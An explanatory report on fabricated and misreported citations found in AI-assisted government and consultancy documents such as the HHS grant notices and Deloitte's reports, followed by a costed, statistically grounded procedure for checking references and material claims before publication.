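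| Body literacy | HHS itself had noted that teaching standards barely existed, there seemed to be no suitable programmes to repeat, and the cited studies appeared not to exist or not to support the claims | In part |
| Contraception, parental opt-outs and explicit content | HHS had ignored contrary evidence or practical problems | No |
| Changes of policy | HHS had dropped its review of which programmes work and cut the length of grants from five years to two without properly acknowledging the changes | No |

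The ruling would probably have been the same without the citations. Even the finding on body literacy had other support, including the department's own statement about the lack of standards. Seven accurate references would not have saved the policy either, because they would not have made the rules clearer or explained the changes.

Press coverage gave the citations a larger role. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) opens by reporting that a judge blocked the changes, "ruling that health officials backed the new requirements" with studies that appear not to exist. A reader could easily conclude that the judge blocked the policy because of its references. The headline could also mislead, since the judge did not restore the cancelled grants. It was unclear whether this court or the Court of Federal Claims had the power to restore them. A policy paper that cited the news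 story for either point would repeat a distortion, even though the story is real and mostly accurate.

The injunction stops HHS from applying the new policy, including through the two notices, but allows it to invite applications under the earlier rules. In September the plaintiffs asked the court to make the department hold the money, and the two sides were still arguing about this on the 16th, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings.

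It is harder to judge whether the department's own decision depended on the false studies. Its lawyer told the court that the notices "reflect the administration's priorities", which suggests that officials had chosen the policy first and looked for evidence afterwards. But the claim about girls remaining abstinent still mattered because it connected body literacy to the programme's legal purpose of reducing teenage pregnancy, and the notices cited little else that could do so.

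Even a non-specialist who looked up two of the seven articles at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one that was not as cited. Apparently, either nobody did this before HHS published the notices or nobody acted on the result.

### Deloitte's reports for Australia and Newfoundland

In August 2025, Australia's employment department published a Deloitte review of the system the department uses to penalise jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The review cited research that does not exist and contained invented quotations, including one attributed to a court judgment, according to *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report* (Orland, 2025).

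Christopher Rudge, a law academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors in Deloitte's report. He became suspicious because it credited a law professor he knew of with a book outside her field. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, which disclosed Deloitte's use of GPT-4o and cited 127 sources, down from 141. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

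Deloitte agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 that the government paid for the report, a figure given in Xira's *Law Professor Catches Deloitte Using Made-Up AI Hallucinations In Government Report* (2025). Some summaries mistake this full fee for the refund.

A second case came to light in Canada in November 2025, when *The Independent*, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported that a health workforce plan Deloitte had written for the province contained at least four false citations. Some named real researchers as authors of papers they had not written. The province had paid about C$1.6 million for the plan. Deloitte said it had not used AI to write the plan, but had used it selectively to support a small number of research citations. It promised to correct the citations and stood by its recommendations.

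The Canadian errors may have mattered more to the conclusions, because some of the false papers were cited to support statements about cost-effectiveness. A province deciding whether to pay nurses retention bonuses, for example, needs to know whether the bonuses work and what they cost. If the only study cited on this does not exist, the recommendation may still be right, but the report gives no reason to believe it.

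Some reference errors in consultants' reports have no known link to AI, and one faulty reference is weak evidence about how an author wrote a report. Retraction Watch alerted Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council to a faulty reference in a report the council had commissioned from KPMG, and the council said it would work with the firm to correct the error.

### South Africa, the White House and ENISA

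South Africa's draft national AI policy listed 67 sources, at least six of which were fabricated. Reuters reported that the fabricated sources were apparently AI-generated and that the government withdrew the draft in April 2026. Withdrawing it was relatively easy because the policy was not yet in force. The government also did not have to defend the other 61 sources, or work out which proposals had relied on the six, before continuing with the policy.

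In May 2025, the White House published the *Make America Healthy Again* report on the causes of chronic disease in children. NOTUS, a Washington news site, checked its references and found seven studies that did not seem to exist. The supposed lead author of one, a paper on anxiety in adolescents, told reporters that she had not written it. The White House did not withdraw the report. It blamed formatting problems, issued a corrected version and said that the substance was unaffected. It did not admit that anyone had used AI.

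Marcus and colleagues, whose results appear in the comparison with human authors, judged about a fifth of the report's citations to peer-reviewed studies, or about 31 citations, to be seriously wrong. Replacing the seven invented studies would have left most of those errors in the report.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got 26 of 492 footnotes wrong in its reports on threats to governments and companies. A wrong footnote leaves readers unable to confirm the report's account of an attack, though the attack may still have happened. This is serious because organisations may rely on such accounts when deciding what to defend against.

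For five of the documents, it is possible to compare the reported errors with the length of the reference list.

| Document | What was counted | Number | References in total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS funding notices | Articles not found as cited | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| Deloitte's Australian report | Net fall in sources after correction | 14 | 141 | 10% |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Fabricated sources | At least 6 | 67 | At least 9% |
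| ENISA's threat reports | Wrong footnotes | 26 | 492 | 5% |
| *Make America Healthy Again* report | Studies that did not seem to exist | 7 | 522 | 1% |

The shares help explain how a long document can get through review with these errors. Someone who checked ten of ENISA's footnotes at random would, more often than not, have found nothing wrong. The shares can't be used to rank the five documents, because the errors differ and nobody checked all the documents in the same way.

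### The report on age checks for social media

Australia's parliament voted in November 2024 to ban children under 16 from social media. In 2025, the communications minister, Anika Wells, published an evaluation of age-checking technologies. The British organisation Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS) carried out the evaluation, which cost A$3.48 million.

A submission to a later Senate inquiry identified at least two citations that looked AI-generated in one chapter of the report on Australia's social media ban for children. Týden's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026) describes how *The Guardian* then examined the same chapter and found six citations with errors. Some DOIs led nowhere, and others led to different articles. In other cases, the author, journal and year did not match.

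ACCS first told *The Guardian* that it had not used AI. It later acknowledged using ChatGPT to rewrite and shorten some paragraphs, but denied using it to produce content or references, and said it had always checked that its references were genuine. The denial may be sincere, because an AI assistant asked to shorten a paragraph can alter a citation in it, and someone who checked the references only before the edit would not notice. But with six faulty citations in one chapter, ACCS probably did not check the final text.

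Most of the report describes ACCS's own tests of existing products. The faulty citations were in a chapter on new technologies that might be used in future, so they cast little doubt on the test results. They weaken the chapter's account of what might soon be possible. They could not have influenced the original vote, because parliament had passed the ban months before the report came out.

### The Guardian's audit of submissions to parliament

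*The Guardian* also looked for the same problem in documents that outsiders submit to the Australian parliament. Parliamentary committees invite evidence from companies, charities, academics and the public, and may use it when recommending changes to the law. In September 2026, the newspaper reported that at least 39 research documents submitted to parliamentarians misreported scientific research or contained invented references, according to Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026). A professor of regulation and governance at the Australian National University warned that parliamentarians could make decisions based on evidence that does not exist.

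The audit counted both invented references and misreported studies. Checking that a reference exists can reveal an invented one, but finding a misreported study requires checking whether it supports the claim. A submission that misreports real studies will therefore look sound unless a reporter reads them.

This is why the count of 39 is a minimum. A newspaper also needs strong evidence before it reports that a reference is false, so it would have good reason to leave out doubtful cases, such as an old report that has disappeared from the web. Many more submissions could contain errors that nobody has found or could prove.

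The count also doesn't show how often committees were misled. A committee might quote a false claim in its report or ignore the submission. To find out, someone would have to trace each false claim from the submission to the committee's recommendations.

Committees had encountered this problem before. RIMPA's *Parliament Withdraws Submission Containing AI-Generated Inaccuracies* quotes Senator Richard Colbeck telling colleagues that a submission made using AI and sent to a joint committee "turned out to have false information". Downie (2026), in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms*, reports that a Senate inquiry into misinformation about climate and energy found AI-generated fake content in some of the submissions it received.

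Submissions can also help to correct the record, as the age-check case shows. The person who reported those citations to the Senate had no official role in reviewing the evaluation. Rudge, NOTUS and *The Independent* also had no official role in reviewing the reports in which they found errors.

### How authors responded

Authors who admitted using AI did so only after someone had questioned their references, and they usually described a limited use. Deloitte named a model in the corrected Australian report, and in Canada it acknowledged using AI for a few citations. ACCS acknowledged using AI for editing. Readers cannot easily check these accounts because they cannot see the prompts or earlier drafts. The accounts also depend on what managers know about how their staff worked.

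The consequences depended less on the number of false references than on who could force a response. The plaintiffs in the HHS case had sued, so the department had to answer to a judge. The Australian employment department could seek a refund under its contract. Readers of the White House report had neither a lawsuit nor a contract to rely on, and they received a corrected document.

### Whether the findings stand without the false references

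Deloitte and the White House both argued that their conclusions did not depend on the false references. This can be true, because a long report has many citations for background facts, and an author could delete some of them without changing any recommendation. The argument is most convincing when the main evidence does not come from the cited sources, as in the age-check evaluation, where ACCS had tested the products itself.

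Deloitte's Australian report is a less clear case. A review of a computer system rests partly on examining the system, and a false academic reference would not change what the reviewers found. But Rudge noticed that in the corrected version, several real sources sometimes replaced a single invented one. He took this as a sign that the original claim had not come from any particular source. If so, Deloitte found sources for claims it had already made, as a model does when it answers from memory and then searches for something to cite.

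An author who replaces a fabricated citation by looking only for sources that agree with the published sentence will not find out whether the rest of the literature disagrees. The claim may still be true, and the new sources might support it better than the fabricated one would have. But to defend the finding properly, the author would have to search again without assuming the answer and be prepared to change the sentence.

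Rudge also argued that readers could not trust the recommendations when Deloitte had not disclosed how it had produced the analysis. The false references alone do not justify that conclusion, since a flawed report can still make sound recommendations. But the argument rightly puts the burden on Deloitte to show that the recommendations were unaffected, because Deloitte knew which parts of its work had involved GPT-4o and its readers did not.

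The defence would be harder to use in the HHS case, and the department did not try it. US courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. Judge Cooper applied this rule at the hearing when he refused to consider a milder reading of the new policy from the department's lawyer, because the notices contained no such limits. By the same logic, HHS could not easily defend its claims about body literacy by finding real studies later.

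In some documents, a citation is the reason for the decision. The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* reports that Tasmania's parole board banned Neill-Fraser, who had been convicted of murder, from speaking to the media, and that a document the board used contained invented court cases. The discovery helped to overturn the ban. This case did not involve a policy paper, but policy papers also contain legal arguments. A paper that recommends a new power because a court approved a similar one loses most of its argument if that judgment does not exist.

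Even if a conclusion is just as strong without a false reference, the reference made it look better supported than it was. False references also suggest that nobody opened the sources, which is a reason to doubt the document's other citations. An author's statement that the findings are unaffected is therefore worth little unless the author has checked those citations too. A more useful correction would list each false reference, the claim it was cited for, and what evidence now supports that claim.

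### Why these cases do not give an error rate

News coverage can make false citations in policy documents seem more or less common than they are. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collects five cases in which AI-generated errors embarrassed governments. Governments publish far more documents than that, but nobody has looked up the references in most of them. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many documents were checked and found sound, which journalists rarely report.

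The Guardian's count has the same limitation. If reporters had checked 500 submissions, 39 would be about 8%, but if they had checked 10,000, it would be about 0.4%. The climate inquiry alone received 247 written submissions, so parliament must receive a large number of documents across all its inquiries.

The documents that people check are also unusual. Opponents of a policy have a reason to look up its references, and lawyers whose clients had just lost their funding scrutinized the HHS notices. Journalists look into expensive consultancy reports and politically controversial papers. These documents might have more errors than average, perhaps because officials wrote them in a hurry, or fewer, because important papers get more review. Readers may never open the sources of a routine paper on parking rules, and nobody outside government can check a confidential briefing for a minister.

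Chance also played a part in the discovery, because Rudge knew enough about the supposed author of one invented book to doubt that she had written it. The same book might have gone unnoticed under the name of an obscure foreign academic.

The known cases also overrepresent the errors that are easiest to detect. Anyone can search for a title, and a journalist can explain in a sentence that a study does not exist. Showing that a document overstates a real study takes much longer, and the author can dispute the judgement. The HHS case is an exception because Talmor's team also compared the real articles with the claims, but few readers have as strong a reason to do so.

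Other evidence suggests that these less visible errors are far more common. Hui and colleagues found a 40% error rate in British policy documents that they had not picked out as suspicious. Onweller and colleagues found that nearly all the commercial models' links worked, but many of the linked pages did not support the claims. If AI-assisted policy papers are similar, most of their bad citations lead to real works, and a search for invented titles would miss them.

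## How much checking a policy paper needs

An official approving an AI-assisted paper should make sure someone has looked up every reference, because this is fairly quick and a sample can easily miss a fabricated one. Reading the source behind each claim takes much longer, and doing so for the material claims and a random sample of the rest is usually enough. For a briefing with 60 references and 150 cited claims, all of these checks would take roughly 22 hours.

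### How to find the material claims

The checker starts by writing the recommendation in one sentence and listing the claims that must be true for it to be right. For each claim, the checker asks what the department would do differently if that claim were false. Some of these claims may have no citation or may not appear in the paper at all.

Suppose an official uses the invented bus pass trial to recommend free passes for all jobseekers under 25. If a three-month pass costs £150, 100 passes cost £15,000. At the trial's gain of three percentage points, three more people would be in work, at £5,000 each. That is below the department's limit of £8,000 per extra person in work.

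| Claim in the paper | What would change if it were false | Material? |
|---|---|---|
| The pass raised employment by three percentage points | Below about 1.9 points, the scheme would cost too much | Yes |
| A pass costs £150 | Above £240, the scheme would cost too much | Yes |
| The trial city resembles the rest of the country | The department would need a wider trial first | Yes |
| Bus use has fallen since 2019 | Nothing | No |
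| Another country has a similar scheme | The paper would lose an example | No |

The size of an error matters too. If a pass really costs £160, the author should correct the figure, but the recommendation stands. Background claims can also matter collectively. If ten claims about how badly young people need transport were all unsupported, the department might reasonably ask whether there was a problem to solve.

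When a paper omits a relevant study, it also helps to ask whether including it would change the paper's conclusions. Fang and colleagues quote the 2026 reviewer guidelines of ICML, a large AI conference, which tell reviewers to consider this.

A claim is safer with several independent sources than with one, because the others may still support it if one doesn't. If each citation had a 20% chance of not supporting the claim, and the errors were unrelated, two citations would both fail only 4% of the time. But a ministry report, a charity briefing and a news story that all repeat one trial's result count as a single source. The checker should trace each citation back to whoever collected the data.

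A person should make the final judgement on material claims, because models seem to be worse at checking the claims that matter most. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims that models had made when answering questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. About a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and most of the others gave related information. All six models they tested judged the direct answers less accurately than the related claims, although the gap was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, judged 67% of the direct answers correctly and 77% of the related claims.

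### The checks, step by step

Suppose 30 of the briefing's 150 cited claims are material. The team could then work as follows:

1. Run a reference checker on all 60 references, and look up by hand every reference it cannot match. This might be 25 of them, because policy papers cite many reports and laws that scholarly indexes omit.
2. Have two people list the material claims separately, then combine their lists.
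3. Read the source for each of the 30 material claims, and record the page, the supporting passage and a verdict.
4. For the four claims on which the recommendation depends most, search for studies that found something different.
5. Choose 30 of the other 120 claims at random and check those too.
6. Ask someone other than the drafter to recheck five material claims, read the record of the others and sign off the paper.

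Sorting the claims by source before the third step lets the checker open each reference only once, which helps because a reference supports 2.5 claims on average.

The person who signs off needs a specific task, because reviewers tend to trust references. In *GhostCite*'s survey of 30 peer reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. The drafter should also give the person signing off a copy of each source with the relevant page marked. When Fang and colleagues surveyed 203 reviewers, 88% said they lacked time to verify citations, 63% had trouble finding the relevant passage and 40% had trouble getting access to the source.

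Recording a verdict for each claim matters because doubts alone may not change what people do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that showed which claims in an AI-written answer the source papers supported. The researchers trusted the answers less than when they saw ordinary citations, but they did not make more changes to the AI-written text. A form that asks for a verdict on each claim makes it harder to notice a problem and leave it unaddressed.

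### What a sample can and cannot show

Suppose a document has N references, k of them bad, and a checker picks n at random. The chance of missing every bad one is C(N − k, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten references are bad and the checker picks three, 56 of the 120 possible selections include no bad reference, so the checker would miss both 47% of the time.

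A random sample of ten from the 67 sources in South Africa's draft AI policy would have missed all six known fabrications 36% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a checker would have needed to look up 26 sources.

Sampling works even less well when there is only one bad reference. In a briefing with 60 references, a checker would have to look up 57 to have a 95% chance of finding it, so the existence check should cover the whole list. Software makes that affordable. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, reports that programs using fixed rules cost a fraction of a cent per reference and that a single query to a language model costs cents. The model-based checkers raise enough false alarms that they are worthwhile mainly when many references are bad or a person reviews the results.

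Sampling is more useful for claims that are not material, because a few errors in them would not undermine the paper. The table gives the chance that a sample from the briefing's 120 other claims would contain no unsupported claims.

| Unsupported claims among the 120 | Sample of 10 | Sample of 30 | Sample of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 42% | 12% |
| 6 | 59% | 17% | 1% |
| 12 | 33% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
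| 24 | 10% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Checking a sample of 30 claims would almost certainly reveal a problem in a draft where a fifth of the claims were unsupported, a rate that was among the better results for deep research agents. If a draft had only three bad claims, the sample would often miss all of them.

A paper can contain unsupported claims even if a sample of its claims has none. If 30 claims sampled from a very long document are all sound, the document's error rate could still be as high as about 10% (at 95% confidence). For the briefing, which has 120 claims, the same result would mean at most nine unsupported claims, or 7.5%. That is close to the 8% of claims with major errors in medical journals, so it may be acceptable for background material.

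These figures assume that the checker recognises every bad claim. The specialists in Huang's test missed at least a quarter of the planted errors when they worked alone. If a checker catches only 70% of unsupported claims, a clean sample of 30 from a long document is still consistent with an error rate of about 14%.

If two of the 30 claims fail, the best estimate is that eight of the 120 are unsupported, but as many as 21 could be, so the team should probably check all 120. If only one fails, it makes sense to check the other claims that cite the same source or come from the same section.

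The team should pick the sample with a random number generator, since errors often cluster and the first 30 claims may not be typical. Huang and colleagues instead chose claims that seemed especially important or risky, which is a good way to find errors. A policy team can do the same with exact statistics or claims about causes, but it should leave those results out of the estimate, because the percentages above apply only to random samples.

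### How many hours the checks take

| Step | Amount | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | 60 references by software, 25 of them also by hand | 5 by hand | 2.6 |
| List the material claims | Whole paper | – | 2 |
| Support check, material claims | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Search for missing studies | 4 claims | 30 | 2 |
| Support check, sample | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Sign-off | 5 claims, plus an hour of reading | 20 | 2.7 |
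| Total | | | About 22 |

Most of these times are assumptions, but researchers have timed some support checks. Niwa's three annotators each judged all 1,913 claims, which took 294 hours in total, or about three minutes per judgement. The three judgements on each claim cost about $7.50 in total. However, Niwa and colleagues had already gathered the web pages, and they left out PDFs, which are often long and common in policy papers' citations, because reading dozens of pages would have cost too much.

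At the other extreme, the specialists in Huang's test spent more than 400 hours on about 600 sentences, or roughly 40 minutes per sentence. They did four rounds of checking and compared the sentences with all the published research rather than one source.

If every claim took three minutes, the total for the briefing would fall to about 11 hours. If each material claim took 40 minutes, the total would rise to about 34 hours. Checking all 120 other claims, at six minutes each, would add nine hours to the central estimate.

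### Whether checking cancels the time saved

The UK Foreign Office's programme allows six days for a rapid evidence review, or 45 hours at seven and a half hours a day. If an AI research assistant halved that, the 22 hours of checks would use up almost all the time saved. Checking every claim would take about 31 hours, so the review would take longer than it would without the assistant.

But a careful author does much of this checking anyway. Someone who writes a paper without AI has to read the main sources, which covers much of the ten hours allotted to material claims. A paper written by a person also needs someone to sign it off. Part of the time the assistant appears to save comes from skipping the reading, so counting all the checks as extra work is misleading.

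Studies of other kinds of report suggest that AI drafting can save time even after the extra review is counted. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026), an assessor of damaged medical equipment wrote three reports with an AI drafting tool and three without. The tool halved writing time and cut document research time by a third. Final review took twice as long, but total time fell by 30%. Six reports are too few for a reliable figure.

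Doctors in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) reported no significant time savings. They changed only about 8% of the text in 24 AI-written drafts, but had to check all of it because they were responsible for the content.

The evidence from policy research is mixed. Avis and colleagues asked ten researchers to use AI tools on 19 papers for the Foreign Office between October 2024 and April 2025. Of their comments on speed, 44% were positive, 6% negative and 50% mixed. But the researchers rated the tools' contribution as superficial for 11 papers and ideal for only four. The tools helped most at the start, when researchers were getting to know a topic.

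Checking may not get faster as models improve. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that newer models cite more court cases per document, including less familiar ones that can take longer to verify. A team that postpones checking builds up what *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) calls "verification debt" and may have to do the checks after publication, when corrections are public.

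An assistant may save little time on a short legal note. If the note makes ten claims, all of them may be material, and an author who has to read every source could write the note with little extra work. An assistant is more likely to save time on a long paper with a lot of background, or when the author uses it only to search.

### Measures to take before drafting

The most direct way for an author to shorten the checks is to ask the assistant for the supporting passage beside each claim. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, timed people checking AI-written summaries of English news stories. They took 31 seconds per claim when the summary cited whole documents, 14 when it cited exact passages, and 9 when a different system cited even shorter passages. Policy reports are longer than news stories, so each check would take longer, but having the passage supplied would also save more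 time.

The order of the passages can also matter. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people reached the right verdict 94% of the time when a model ranked the evidence and showed it one sentence at a time. The rate was lower, at 74%, when the model only selected the evidence, mostly because more people gave up.

Reading a model's explanation is faster than reading the evidence, but riskier. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people took 2.5 minutes to check a claim using Wikipedia passages and one minute using ChatGPT's explanation. Overall accuracy was about the same, but the explanations misled people when ChatGPT was wrong.

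The author should search the source for each passage the assistant quotes, because the wording may not be exact. *EVis+* (2026) checked 1,338 passages that an AI tool for earth scientists had presented as quotations. Only 24% matched the literature word for word, 42% were nearly exact, 27% were paraphrases, and 7% could not be traced. A text search takes seconds and finds every altered quotation, but the author still has to judge whether the change matters.

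Giving a model the documents makes it much less likely to cite works that don't exist, but it can create legal problems. Avis and colleagues banned uploads in their pilot for legal and confidentiality reasons. They warn that some tools require users to promise that they own the copyright in anything they upload, and to pay the supplier's legal costs if someone sues. A department should read these terms before it uploads journal articles or confidential drafts.

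Access to a university library helped two tools find many more relevant articles in the test on severe storms. The evidence for limiting the number of sources is weaker. Citations became less reliable as Onweller's agents searched more, but Singha Roy found that the number of documents cited had little effect. A shorter list takes less time to check but may leave out an important study.

The assistant can also check its own citations before the author sees them. In *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026), which studied reports on the novelty of research papers, this raised the share of supported citations from 90% to 94%. That would remove more than a third of the unsupported citations, but the author would still have to look for the rest.

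### What official guidance would catch

Fourie and colleagues published the CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) in July 2026. Rigour, the most relevant to citations, requires policymakers to treat a model's output as unverified until they have compared it with original sources. Done fully, this would catch fabricated references, unsupported citations and distortion. But the principles do not specify how many claims to check or which to check first, so a busy team could claim to follow them after looking up a few references.

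The other principles help indirectly. Accountability requires a named person to answer for each decision a model contributed to, which gives that person a reason to open the sources. Fairness requires policymakers to look for groups and perspectives that the model has under-represented, which may turn up missing evidence. Transparency requires them to disclose how they used the model, in more detail if it contributed to the substance. This helps a checker decide where to look for errors, though it doesn't identify particular ones.

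*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) proposes that governments trace every reference in an AI-assisted report to a credible source, and audit commissioned research before publication. Software can do much of the tracing, but tracing alone would miss real sources that do not support the claims they are cited for. George also notes that *The Washington Post* found a marker left by OpenAI's software in dozens of footnotes in the *Make America Healthy Again* report. Searching a draft for such markers is easy, but an author can delete them and leave the false references in place.

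*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* proposes attaching a DOI to each citation so that software can check the citation against the official record. This would work well for journal articles but poorly for government reports, which often have no DOI.

In a protocol, the McGuinness Institute (2025), a New Zealand think tank, tells researchers to look for minority views and find any primary source the AI output has left out, such as a current policy or rule.

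The Foreign Office pilot let researchers use AI tools to search and screen studies but not to write the reviews. A person who writes the text has more chance to notice that a source does not fit the claim. By contrast, George describes the US government's main guidance on AI for civilian agencies as aiming to speed up adoption while keeping minimum safeguards for high-impact systems. Meeting both aims would not necessarily prevent an agency from publishing a false footnote.

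| Rule or proposal | Fabricated references | Unsupported citations and distortion | Relevant work left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT: rigour | Yes | Yes, for the claims people check | No |
| CRAFT: fairness | No | No | Partly |
| George: trace every reference | Yes | No | No |
| DOI for each citation | Yes, if the work should have a DOI | No | No |
| McGuinness Institute protocol | No | Partly | Yes |
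| Foreign Office pilot: no AI-written text | Mostly | Partly | No |

A department that hires consultants can write its checks into the contract. Australia's employment department got its partial refund from Deloitte only after publication. A contract could instead require the consultant to disclose any use of AI and to supply the supporting passage for each material claim. It could also let the department check 30 other claims at random before making the final payment. The consultant would have a reason to check every claim because it would not know which 30 the department would pick.

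The department should not reject a report over a single failure in that sample. If 8% of claims were seriously wrong, as in medical journals, a sample of 30 would contain at least one about 92% of the time. A fairer contract term would require the consultant to correct the errors, recheck the rest of the report and pass a second random sample.
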